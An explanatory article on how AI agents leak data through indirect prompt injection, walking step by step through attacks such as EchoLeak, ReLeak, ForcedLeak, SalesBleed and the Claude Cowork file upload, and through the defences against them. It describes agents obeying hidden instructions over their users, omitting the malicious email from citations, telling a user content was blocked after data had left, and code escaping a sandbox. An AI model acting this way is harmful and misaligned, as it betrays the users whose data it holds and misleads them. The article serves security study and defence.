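# Data exfiltration from AI agents, and the data and device controls against it

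## How an AI agent can leak the data it is allowed to read

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data to a party who is not entitled to it. In ordinary computer security, it usually happens at the end of a break-in, when an intruder copies out valuable data. An AI agent can leak data without a break-in. A company lets the agent read its mail, files or customer records because it needs them to be useful, and the agent then sends some of that material to the wrong party during what looks like normal work.

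An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with some access to a user's or an organisation's data. The model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The tools are ordinary programs that can, for example, search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or run a command on a computer.

### How a tool call works

A model cannot send an email. It can only write out a request for one, and some other program has to act on the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the exchange:

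1. The application sends the model the user's message, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs that each one takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (for example, the mail search tool and today's date).
3. The application runs the tool and collects the output.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the output added at the end.
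5. The model either makes another tool call, which starts the cycle again, or writes its final answer.

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to the documentation. Ordinary software handles every request before it is executed, so a fixed rule in that software can block a request whatever the model has written. The fourth step also matters for leaks. The whole conversation, which engineers call the context, goes back to the model on every round, so a salary figure from the second round is still available when the model composes a web address in the sixth.

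Anthropic runs the code for some tools, including web search and page fetching, on its own servers. These servers usually report what ran to the customer's application only after the code has finished, so the customer depends on the checks and settings Anthropic provides.

### Why instructions and data run together

The developer's instructions, the user's question, a web page and an email from a stranger all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database can never execute the text. A language model has no separate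 input for data, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system can add a line of hidden text to their CV telling the tool to approve the application, and the model treats that data as a command.

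In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into giving an answer that its developer has forbidden. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the model's developer, but an injection can let an attacker steal from the user by using the user's own access.

Developers label the text with special markers that show which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give the two different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not "a hard security boundary".

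In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) help to explain why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effect on that activity. The researchers then tested it on text whose style didn't match its label. In one conversation, text labelled as user text but written in the style of a model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, so the style had overridden the label. The degree of this confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

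Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Suppose that someone examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether its source was trusted or untrusted, with equal odds beforehand. The lowest achievable error rate is

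$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the best possible guesser is wrong one time in a hundred. Some overlap is certain when the text first enters the model, because a given token becomes the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can encode one message in endlessly many ways, and that no finite training can certify the same behaviour for all of them.

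The result has three limits. For the deeper layers of the model, where context has altered the numbers, the paper assumes the overlap rather than deriving it. The formula rules out an error of zero but allows a very small one. The theorem does not apply where a program outside the model decides whether a tool call may run.

Injection attempts now succeed much less often than they used to. In a 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, the firm Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with an automatic check on the agent's actions switched on. None succeeded. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes, welcomed the figure but wanted more independent confirmation. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, and a real attacker can choose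 the method and try again.

Early injections were blunt commands. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble scams aimed at people. Such an attack might be a plausible work email with some background, a few action items and an assurance that the assistant has full authority. One such email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked in half of the tests. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss these messages because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

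### A leak from an inbox

In an invented example, Maria, who runs sales at a small manufacturer, asks an AI agent with access to her mailbox and the web to summarise the morning's email. In one of the twelve new messages, the finance director says the company will bid £2,310,000 for a contract the next day. Another message looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains, in small, pale type, an instruction for AI assistants to find the bid price and open a certain web page with that price added to the address.

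The model requests the new messages. The mail software confirms that Maria may read them and returns all twelve, so the price and the hidden paragraph are now in the same context. The model then requests a web page whose address ends in the price, 2310000, and the application fetches it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page gives the site the full address. Sites commonly keep these addresses in their logs. Maria gets a decent summary of the twelve emails, but whoever sent the newsletter opens the log and reads the price.

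Nobody stole a password, and the access check was correct because Maria was entitled to read the finance director's email. But no check covered where the number could go afterwards.

Willison calls the combination in Maria's assistant the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The theft needs all three. Without access to the finance director's email, the assistant would have no price to send. If it handled only text that outsiders couldn't influence, the hidden paragraph would never reach the model. Without a way to send data out, the model might still follow the hidden instructions and spoil the summary, but the price would stay inside the company. Meta's Rule of Two uses the same reasoning to set a limit for designers.

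Of the three conditions, Willison regards the ability to send data out as by far the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. Private data is usually the reason for having the agent, and untrusted text arrives through every mailbox, shared document and support form. David C recommends limiting access instead, so that while a model processes text from some party, it has no more privileges than that party would get. Under that rule, Maria's assistant could not search the mailbox or open web pages while processing a stranger's newsletter.

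Users can also assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. One tool may supply the private data and another the stranger's text. Willison points to a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that had all three parts by itself. It could read public comments that anyone can post, open private projects and publish changes.

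### The outbound channels

An outbound channel is any route by which an agent's output or actions can carry data out. These channels are hard to close because so many everyday functions can carry data.

| Outbound channel | How the data leaves | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | Inside the image's web address, which the displaying app requests | Display of the answer |
| Link | Inside the link's web address | A click, or an automatic preview |
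| Page fetch | Inside the address or search query that the agent submits | A tool call |
| Message | In the text, attachments or recipient list of an email or chat post | A tool call |
| Upload | As a file or form entry in a place that the attacker can read | A tool call |
| Shell command | Through any program on the device that can use the network | A typed command |
| Name lookup | As part of a site name, sent to the server that translates names into network addresses | An attempt to reach the site, even if a firewall then blocks the connection |
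| Tool provider | As the normal input to a tool whose maker keeps or forwards it | Ordinary use of the tool |

An image can leak data even when the model only writes an answer. The app that displays the answer loads the image, and the request for the image carries the data. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used an image in this way. A link can also leak data as soon as the agent replies, before anyone clicks it. Chat apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the security firm PromptArmor points out that fetching the preview sends the same kind of request as a click would.

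An allowlist, which names the only permitted destinations, helps prevent leaks, but a trusted site can itself pass data on. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination. Some trusted sites also store whatever anyone submits. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a case from January 2026 in which the email assistant Superhuman AI allowed images from a Google domain. Google's online forms are on the same domain, and a form will record data included in a web address. One malicious email was enough to make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the fault.

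### Attackers, malicious tools and poor judgement

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its entry AML.T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, defines the technique as using an agent's tools that can perform write operations to get data to an adversary. These include tools that send emails, edit documents, update customer records or generate images. The stolen data travels in the tool's inputs "as part of a seemingly legitimate action" to an inbox, a document or a server that the adversary controls. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) grades the technique "Realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents.

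The definition is a little too narrow if read strictly. Maria's price leaked through a page fetch, which most people would call reading rather than writing. The definition also requires an adversary, but some leaks happen without one.

An outside attacker usually uses indirect prompt injection. The agent's tools are not malicious, and the attacker supplies only text that the agent reads. The attack requires all three of Willison's conditions (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out), so removing any one of them stops it.

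MITRE distinguishes between two places a malicious tool can be poisoned, its description and its code. The model reads the description to learn what the tool does, so instructions placed there work much like a prompt injection. They can even change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool, without the agent ever calling the poisoned one. Poisoned code doesn't need to influence the model. In MITRE's example, an email tool sends the message the agent requested but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The email would leak even if the model were perfectly resistant to injection, because the tool alters the message after the model requests it.

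An agent can leak data through its own poor judgement, without an attacker or a bad tool. It might post an internal document on a public page because that seemed the quickest way to share it, or send a contract to the wrong one of two people with the same surname. Willison treats accidental damage by agents as a separate problem from injection, and worries about it less. But an accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it out, so a company that keeps all untrusted text away from its agent is still exposed.

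Limits on where data can go help against all three causes, but they help least against a malicious tool, because the user has usually approved sending data to it.

### Endpoints, data rules and device protection

Software developers and security teams both deal with these leaks, but they use the word "endpoint" for different things. To a developer, an endpoint, or application programming interface (API) endpoint, is a network address where a service accepts requests. In another case from January 2026 that Willison records, researchers made the agent Claude Cowork upload a user's files to one of Anthropic's own API endpoints, under an account that the attacker controlled. To a security team, an endpoint is a device, as when Microsoft writes of "endpoint devices like laptops and desktops".

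Data governance is an organisation's set of rules and records about what data it holds, how sensitive the data is, and who may use it for what purposes. The US standards agency NIST stresses in its glossary entry *data governance* that data governance processes establish who has authority over the data and who makes decisions about it.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software enforces part of those rules. It recognises sensitive material by labels or by patterns such as card numbers, and blocks or reports its movement to forbidden places. Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention* describes DLP's purpose as stopping users from sharing such data with people who should not have it, an aim that predates AI agents.

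Endpoint protection is software on a device that watches programs, files and network connections and can block them. NIST's *Endpoint Protection Platform* lists antivirus programs, personal firewalls and intrusion detection as examples. Some products already combine endpoint protection with data loss prevention (DLP). For example, the product described in Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* applies DLP rules to sensitive files stored on Windows and Mac computers.

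Where the web request started determines whether any of this would have caught Maria's leak. If the assistant fetched the page from its provider's servers, the request never passed through Maria's laptop, so endpoint protection there had nothing to inspect. If the price had left in the address of an image that Maria's browser loaded, the laptop would have made the request. Even then, the security software would have found only a web address ending in seven digits, with nothing to identify them as a confidential price unless a label on the finance director's email had carried over to the number.

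## Microsoft 365 Copilot: leaks through images, links and code

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs that answers an employee's questions by searching the email, files, internal sites and Teams chats the employee is allowed to read. Anyone outside the company can give it text to read by sending an email. Copilot therefore has two parts of Willison's trifecta by design, private data and untrusted content, and an attacker needs only a way to send data out. Several teams of security researchers repeatedly found such ways between June 2025 and December 2026, and Microsoft fixed them as they were found.

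EchoLeak is the best documented of these attacks. The research group Aim Labs found it in January 2025, reported it privately to Microsoft, and published it on June 11 that year, after Microsoft had fixed it. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and The Next Web reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later set out the steps in a case study, *EchoLeak*. They worked from published material and did not try the attack themselves, so the technical detail rests on what Aim Labs reported.

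### How EchoLeak got past each control

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. It was a zero-click attack, meaning the employee didn't have to do anything except use Copilot as usual.

To answer a question, Copilot searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, rather than reading the whole mailbox. The email therefore had no effect until a question led Copilot to retrieve it. Microsoft does not disclose how Copilot ranks passages, so Ravia's team assumed that it works like common search systems. These turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar subjects, and return the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. An email about a single subject would be close to very few questions, so the team wrote a long one with sections on many everyday office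 matters, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on a range of topics.

Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, meant to block them before they reached the model. It missed this email, which read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned AI. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train these classifiers on. OpenAI's comparison with scams applies here too, since nothing in the email's wording was obviously wrong.

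At this point the stranger's instructions and the company's confidential data were in the same context. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive item in that context and put it in a web address. Ravia considers this the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it without the user's consent. Ravia thinks it deserves its own name because "prompt injection" may be too broad a term to design a defence around. Similarly, programmers developed a specific defence against stack overflows, one kind of memory error, after they had distinguished them from the wider family of buffer overflows.

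The model could now compose the address, but something still had to request it. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, a link's address can go directly after the linked words, or a short label can go there and the address can be given separately, like a footnote. Copilot's output filter removed outside links in the direct form but not in the footnote form, so data could leak if the employee clicked the link.

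Aim Labs removed the need for a click by using an image. Images work almost the same way as links in Markdown, and the filter also missed images written in the footnote form.

### Why the browser sends the data

The data leaves after the model has finished its work. The Copilot page formats the model's answer for display, and the employee's browser requests the image in it, as it would on any website. That request sends the secret out even if no image comes back.

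The dangerous request in this sequence came from the program that displayed the answer, and no tool call sent anything. Having ordinary software check each tool call before running it, as described in the previous section, is valuable, but that check would have found nothing suspicious here.

A different control, the content security policy, covers the browser. A website sends this policy along with a page to list the sites from which the browser may load images, scripts and other material. The browser refuses to load them from anywhere else. Web developers use these policies mainly to limit the damage when an attacker gets code into a page. Copilot's policy did not list the attacker's server, so the browser at first refused to load the image.

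But the list, which Ravia reproduces, has nearly thirty entries for images, and several of them cover every site under a domain such as SharePoint, Teams or Bing. Aim Labs searched the permitted sites for a service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal sites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a preview service in Teams that needed no invitation.

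The final version of the attack used that service as a relay. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy permitted. The request included the attacker's URL, which contained the secret. The Teams server fetched that URL, and the secret appeared in the attacker's log.

The browser enforced the policy correctly throughout. A content security policy controls which sites the browser can contact, but not what those sites do next. It also doesn't check whether a permitted domain still has the same owner, which mattered when a domain on Salesforce's list expired. Software on the employee's laptop would have had much the same limitation, because it would have detected a browser contacting Microsoft Teams, which is routine in many offices.

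Copilot normally names the emails it used for an answer, which might have alerted the employee. The malicious email included a request that its reader not mention it, and Copilot left it out. Reddy and Gujral note that the only odd thing the victim might have seen was a broken image.

### The first repair

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in that Copilot is a real product, but nobody is known to have stolen anything with it.

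Willison, writing on the day of publication, considered EchoLeak less novel than Aim Labs did. He saw it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, in which injected instructions put private data into a link. Aim Labs' version needed no click and got around several defences at once. If Willison is right that the attacks are related, Microsoft could have expected more of them after closing the Teams relay.

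What would a broader repair look like? Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences with six parts of the attack. By their reckoning, four of the eight would stop the final zero-click leak:

- an allowlist of web addresses
- a stricter content security policy
- human approval for outside content
- a relay that fetches an image only if its address carries a valid signature and has not expired

The signature is a clever idea, because an address that the model made up would not have one. By this reasoning, the leak would get through the other four defences, which are tagging outside text, using internal sources by default, restricting the format of answers, and monitoring what leaves.

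These are predictions. The paper refers at one point to "our tests", but its limitations section states that the two researchers ran no experiments. The chart also fits poorly with their argument elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. That argument is more convincing than the chart, because if the email never enters the context, the model never receives the instruction to write the image. This restriction would make Copilot less useful, since employees often want an answer that draws on both a customer's email and the company's own files.

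Reddy and Gujral recommend permitting only the website owner's own sites. This stricter policy also has a gap, because Teams is one of Microsoft's own sites. A shorter list helps only if none of the remaining sites will fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Reddy and Gujral recommend tightening such relays separately.

### New ways in and out, May to August 2026

In May 2026 the outbound channel was the user's own inbox, which received email from Copilot Cowork, a relative of Microsoft 365 Copilot that can work with a user's mail, files and chat history. If the mail program loads images in such an email, data can leave in the image addresses, as it did in EchoLeak. A rule that checks only the recipient won't catch this, because the user is already allowed to see the data.

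SearchLeak, from the security company Varonis, followed in June. The data it could take included emails, meeting details, private company files and the one-time codes that people use to log in to other services (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). A thief who has one of those codes may also be able to enter another account.

Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak needed one click. The link pointed to a genuine microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored its severity 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The Next Web reports that the attack worked against Copilot's enterprise search, which was meant to have extra protection.

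The Next Web traces much of SearchLeak to two kinds of web flaw that security teams have dealt with for years. One is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to fetch an address the outsider chooses, as with the Teams relay in EchoLeak. The other is a race condition in which the browser may act on dangerous content before software has finished removing it from the page. Prompt injection made these flaws dangerous again because it gave an outsider a way to put confidential data into the request.

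By August researchers were also finding ways to make attacks last longer. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, which combined malicious links with memory poisoning. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction into the notes that some assistants keep about a user and add to the context of later conversations. The instruction remains after the user closes the chat and can influence conversations unrelated to the original link. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its servers.

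On August 6, Lahav (2026), of the security company Rubrik, reported a more interactive attack in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*. With EchoLeak, the attacker had to decide in advance what to ask for and hope that the model picked something valuable. With ChatMate, one malicious document opened a channel into the victim's Copilot session. The attacker could send a prompt, read the reply and choose the next question, much as an employee would. Lahav calls this "remote prompt execution".

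ChatMate also involved an escape from Copilot's sandbox, the closed environment that limits what a program can reach. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a similar failure in Cowork. The attacker got in through a malicious Skill, an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a particular kind of task. The Skill could fetch commands from the attacker's server and send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

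### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The work came from Cato AI Labs, which had found EchoLeak before its parent company, Aim Security, became part of Cato Networks in September 2025.

All three started the same way as EchoLeak. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot retrieved it when the employee asked an ordinary work question, even if the employee had never opened it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, an Italian summary of BleepingComputer's report, explains that Copilot did not carry out blunt commands from an email but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's injection classifier had failed against the same approach in 2025.

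The image route nearly repeated EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image whose address held confidential data. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data on to the attacker. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, that SearchLeak used a similar channel but required a click.

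The file route depended on Copilot's newer ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage. Following the attacker's instructions, Copilot saved a document containing a link whose address included confidential data. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the saved file in the background. According to Antipov, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document.

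That delay makes the file route harder to notice than the others. An employee who became suspicious and closed the chat would already have been too late. The request involved neither the employee's browser nor their laptop, so no content security policy applied to it and security software on the laptop could not detect or block it.

The code route was the most direct because it needed no image, link or relay. Copilot has a code interpreter, which runs short Python programs in a sandbox to do calculations or analyse data. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. Cato's researchers got around this restriction and used a program in the sandbox to send confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's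 Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

A sandbox without network access is one of the strongest protections against exfiltration because it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. This failure is therefore more worrying than another gap in a link filter. A security team that had read the documentation could reasonably have treated the interpreter as safe for confidential data and looked for leaks elsewhere.

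Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the patch date for each. The table shows the repair time as a range because the reporting dates cover the three flaws as a group.

| Route | Catalogue number | What contacted the attacker's server | Patched in 2026 | Days from report to patch |
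|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | CVE-2026-78501 | A program in the sandbox | September 17 | 28 to 50 |
| Saved file link | CVE-2026-124132 | Microsoft's background file processing | November 11 | 83 to 105 |
| Image address | CVE-2026-124115 | Bing, after the browser loaded the image | November 15 | 87 to 109 |

Microsoft closed the most direct route first. The image route took the longest, even though it was the one that most resembled earlier attacks.

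Antipov reports that AI agents, directed by the researchers, wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. An attacker could automate the search in the same way, which would make it easier to look for a new gap whenever Microsoft closes an old one.

### Whether the repairs closed one route or all of them

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and all three ReLeak flaws before the researchers published them. It made the fixes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a notice about a separate Copilot flaw, likewise says that customers don't need to do anything. When Cato published ReLeak, it knew of no affected customers and no real attacks.

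The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because a customer could lose data in these attacks and never find out. The attacks leave very little for a victim to notice, and in the image attacks the visible traffic goes to a Microsoft service. Microsoft is better placed to check, since the relays and the background file processing run on its servers, so its statement that EchoLeak had affected nobody is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints.

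Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending Aim's product, so Cato has an interest in that conclusion. But Microsoft patched the flaws, which confirms that they were real.

The history of Bing supports Cato. Bing was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, and SearchLeak used it as a relay a year later. Within ten weeks of The Hacker News' report on SearchLeak, Cato had told Microsoft about another route through Bing, this one requiring no click. Antipov calls the two channels similar rather than identical, so Microsoft may well have closed one path through Bing and missed another. Even if so, the fix left Bing usable as a relay.

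A simple count of flaws is weaker evidence, because more researchers were examining Copilot in 2026 and the product could do more. Nobody publishes the number of failed attempts, so Copilot could have become much harder to attack even as published attacks increased. Some defences did improve. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began to strip images and footnote-style links from incoming external email, and none of the later attacks described here used the Teams relay.

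Still, the repairs seem to have closed only individual routes. In December 2026, as in June 2025, a stranger's email could enter the same context as confidential files and direct what the model did with them. As long as that is possible, every new ability gives attackers another way to try to get data out. The file route became possible because Copilot could create documents, and the code route because it could run code.

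Microsoft could stop this whole class of attacks at the start by keeping outside email separate from internal data unless the user asks for both. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that its patches added such options for certain contexts. Microsoft could also put a single check on all outgoing data, whichever program makes the request. Copilot instead had a filter for links in chat answers, a content security policy for the browser and network isolation for the sandbox. The file route avoided all three because the link was in a document and a Microsoft server requested it.

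Customers can do little to stop these leaks. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, and a company cannot inspect requests that travel between Microsoft's servers and an attacker's. Companies can restrict what Copilot reads, so that a successful attack exposes less data. This works only if Copilot applies the restrictions, and it has occasionally read labelled emails that a customer's policy excluded.

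## Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI: limiting where an agent may send data

A company that cannot keep strangers' text away from its agent can still limit where the agent sends data. This is the most direct control on exfiltration, because it can work even after the model has followed a malicious instruction. Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI have each built such limits. Salesforce compares an address's domain (the name of the site, such as example.com) with a list. Anthropic restricts Claude's page-fetching tool to exact addresses that the model did not write. OpenAI checks whether an exact address is already public, and also offers a setting that stops live web requests. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published ways to bypass the Salesforce and Anthropic limits and an earlier OpenAI limit.

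### ForcedLeak: an allowed domain with a new owner

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce agents answer employees' questions about those records and do routine work on them. Some of the records come from strangers. A standard feature called Web-to-Lead puts a form on a company's public website and stores every entry as a lead, a record of a possible customer.

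Sasi Levi and the security company Noma used this form for an attack they named ForcedLeak. They submitted a lead that contained instructions. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent followed those instructions as well as the employee's request (The Hacker News, 2025). It looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in an image URL, the method EchoLeak had used against Copilot.

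Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the browser from loading this image, but its list of permitted sites included my-salesforce-cms.com. Salesforce had let its registration of that domain lapse without removing it from the list. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying the domain had "become available for purchase". The researchers registered it, and the browser sent the email addresses to their server.

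A domain name goes back on sale when its owner stops paying for it. An allowlist stores only the name, so an entry that was safe when added can later belong to anyone. Requests to that domain would look the same after the change of owner.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and published it on September 25, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Between those dates, Salesforce took back the domain and, on September 8, began enforcing Trusted URLs, a new control that blocks agents from sending output to any outside address not on an approved list. Trusted URLs applies to what the agent writes, whereas the browser's policy applies only when a page tries to load something. Customers have to keep the list up to date, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that Salesforce advised them to add the outside addresses their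 agents depended on, such as feedback forms and external knowledge bases.

### SalesBleed: data in a name lookup

A year later, on September 24, 2026, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of attacks that started with the same public form and got around Trusted URLs. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that the agent in Zenity's test system could read existing customers' accounts as well as the leads. The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so any later question about it could trigger the instructions again.

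Trusted URLs should have blocked the attacker's address. According to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), the check mishandled some domain endings and some special character sequences. A filter has to find the addresses in an agent's answer before it can compare them with a list. If it misses an address that the browser recognises, it never checks that address against the list.

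Poireault (2026) says in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the data left through the domain name system (DNS). A browser must use a site's name to look up its numeric address before contacting it. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a server that the company or its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it queries the name server responsible for the domain. The domain's owner chooses that server and can read its logs.

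The owner can also create any number of longer names under the domain, which lets a name carry data. Suppose an attacker owns example.net, and Maria's assistant from the earlier example writes an address beginning with 2310000.example.net. When Maria's laptop looks up the name, the resolver has no stored answer for it, so it queries the attacker's name server, whose log then contains the bid price. This works even if the laptop never connects to the site or the site doesn't exist. A name can hold up to 253 characters, in parts of at most 63, which is enough for a company's name and the size of a deal.

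A filter on web requests misses this because a lookup is a separate message, sent earlier and to a different server. A firewall that blocks Maria's laptop from contacting example.net will normally still let it contact the resolver, which then passes the name on. A company can close the channel by having the resolver refuse every name that isn't on the allowlist. That is practical for a sandbox that needs four or five sites, but much less so for an employee's browser.

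Removing the address from the agent's answer prevents the lookup, because no program then has a name to look up. Trusted URLs could have prevented the lookup this way if it had recognised the address.

The press accounts of SalesBleed differ on how the data left. Antipov describes an image whose loading sent a request to the attacker's server, and doesn't mention DNS. The two descriptions are compatible, because a browser must look up the name in an image's address before requesting the image. Antipov also reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the data had already been sent. A block that took effect after the lookup but before the browser connected to the server would produce that result.

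SalesBleed had another route through Slack's automatic link previews, where a content security policy on Salesforce's pages has no effect. The agent could also reply in Slack discussions without first asking the employee or clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send staff a phishing link under the name of the company's agent.

Zenity reported the flaws on June 1 and confirmed on August 19 that Salesforce had repaired the address check, a repair Poireault dates to August 18. The last Slack repair, which makes the agent ask for confirmation before it posts, was in place by September 21. 三村 found no public evidence that anyone had used the attacks against a real customer.

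### Claude Cowork: a trusted domain and a stranger's account

ForcedLeak relied on a domain that had changed owners, but an attacker can also receive data through a domain that hasn't. In January 2026, Anthropic released an early version of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. It runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the rest of the user's system. The virtual machine can connect to only a few domains, including the one where Anthropic's own services accept requests.

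PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after the release. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and then uploaded a document found online that claimed to teach the agent how to analyse them. The document contained instructions in white, one-point type, which Cowork followed without ever asking the user for approval. It uploaded the largest file it could find to Anthropic, using an API key the attacker had supplied. Because an API key is a secret code that identifies the customer account a request belongs to, the file arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. The file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

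The network limit worked in that the file went only to Anthropic. The attacker could still read it because the limit did not check the key.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different test, Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections, leaked customer records by the same route. A more resistant model would make such attacks rarer, but data could still leave this way.

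Anthropic already knew about the upload route. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described it in October 2025, before Cowork existed, in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. In that demonstration, Claude saved a user's previous conversation to a file in its code environment, ready for upload. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem. After the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic began to update the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

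In the meantime, Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate a prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this advice was unfair to people who aren't programmers. The advice is also hard to follow because Cowork is partly meant for organising people's files.

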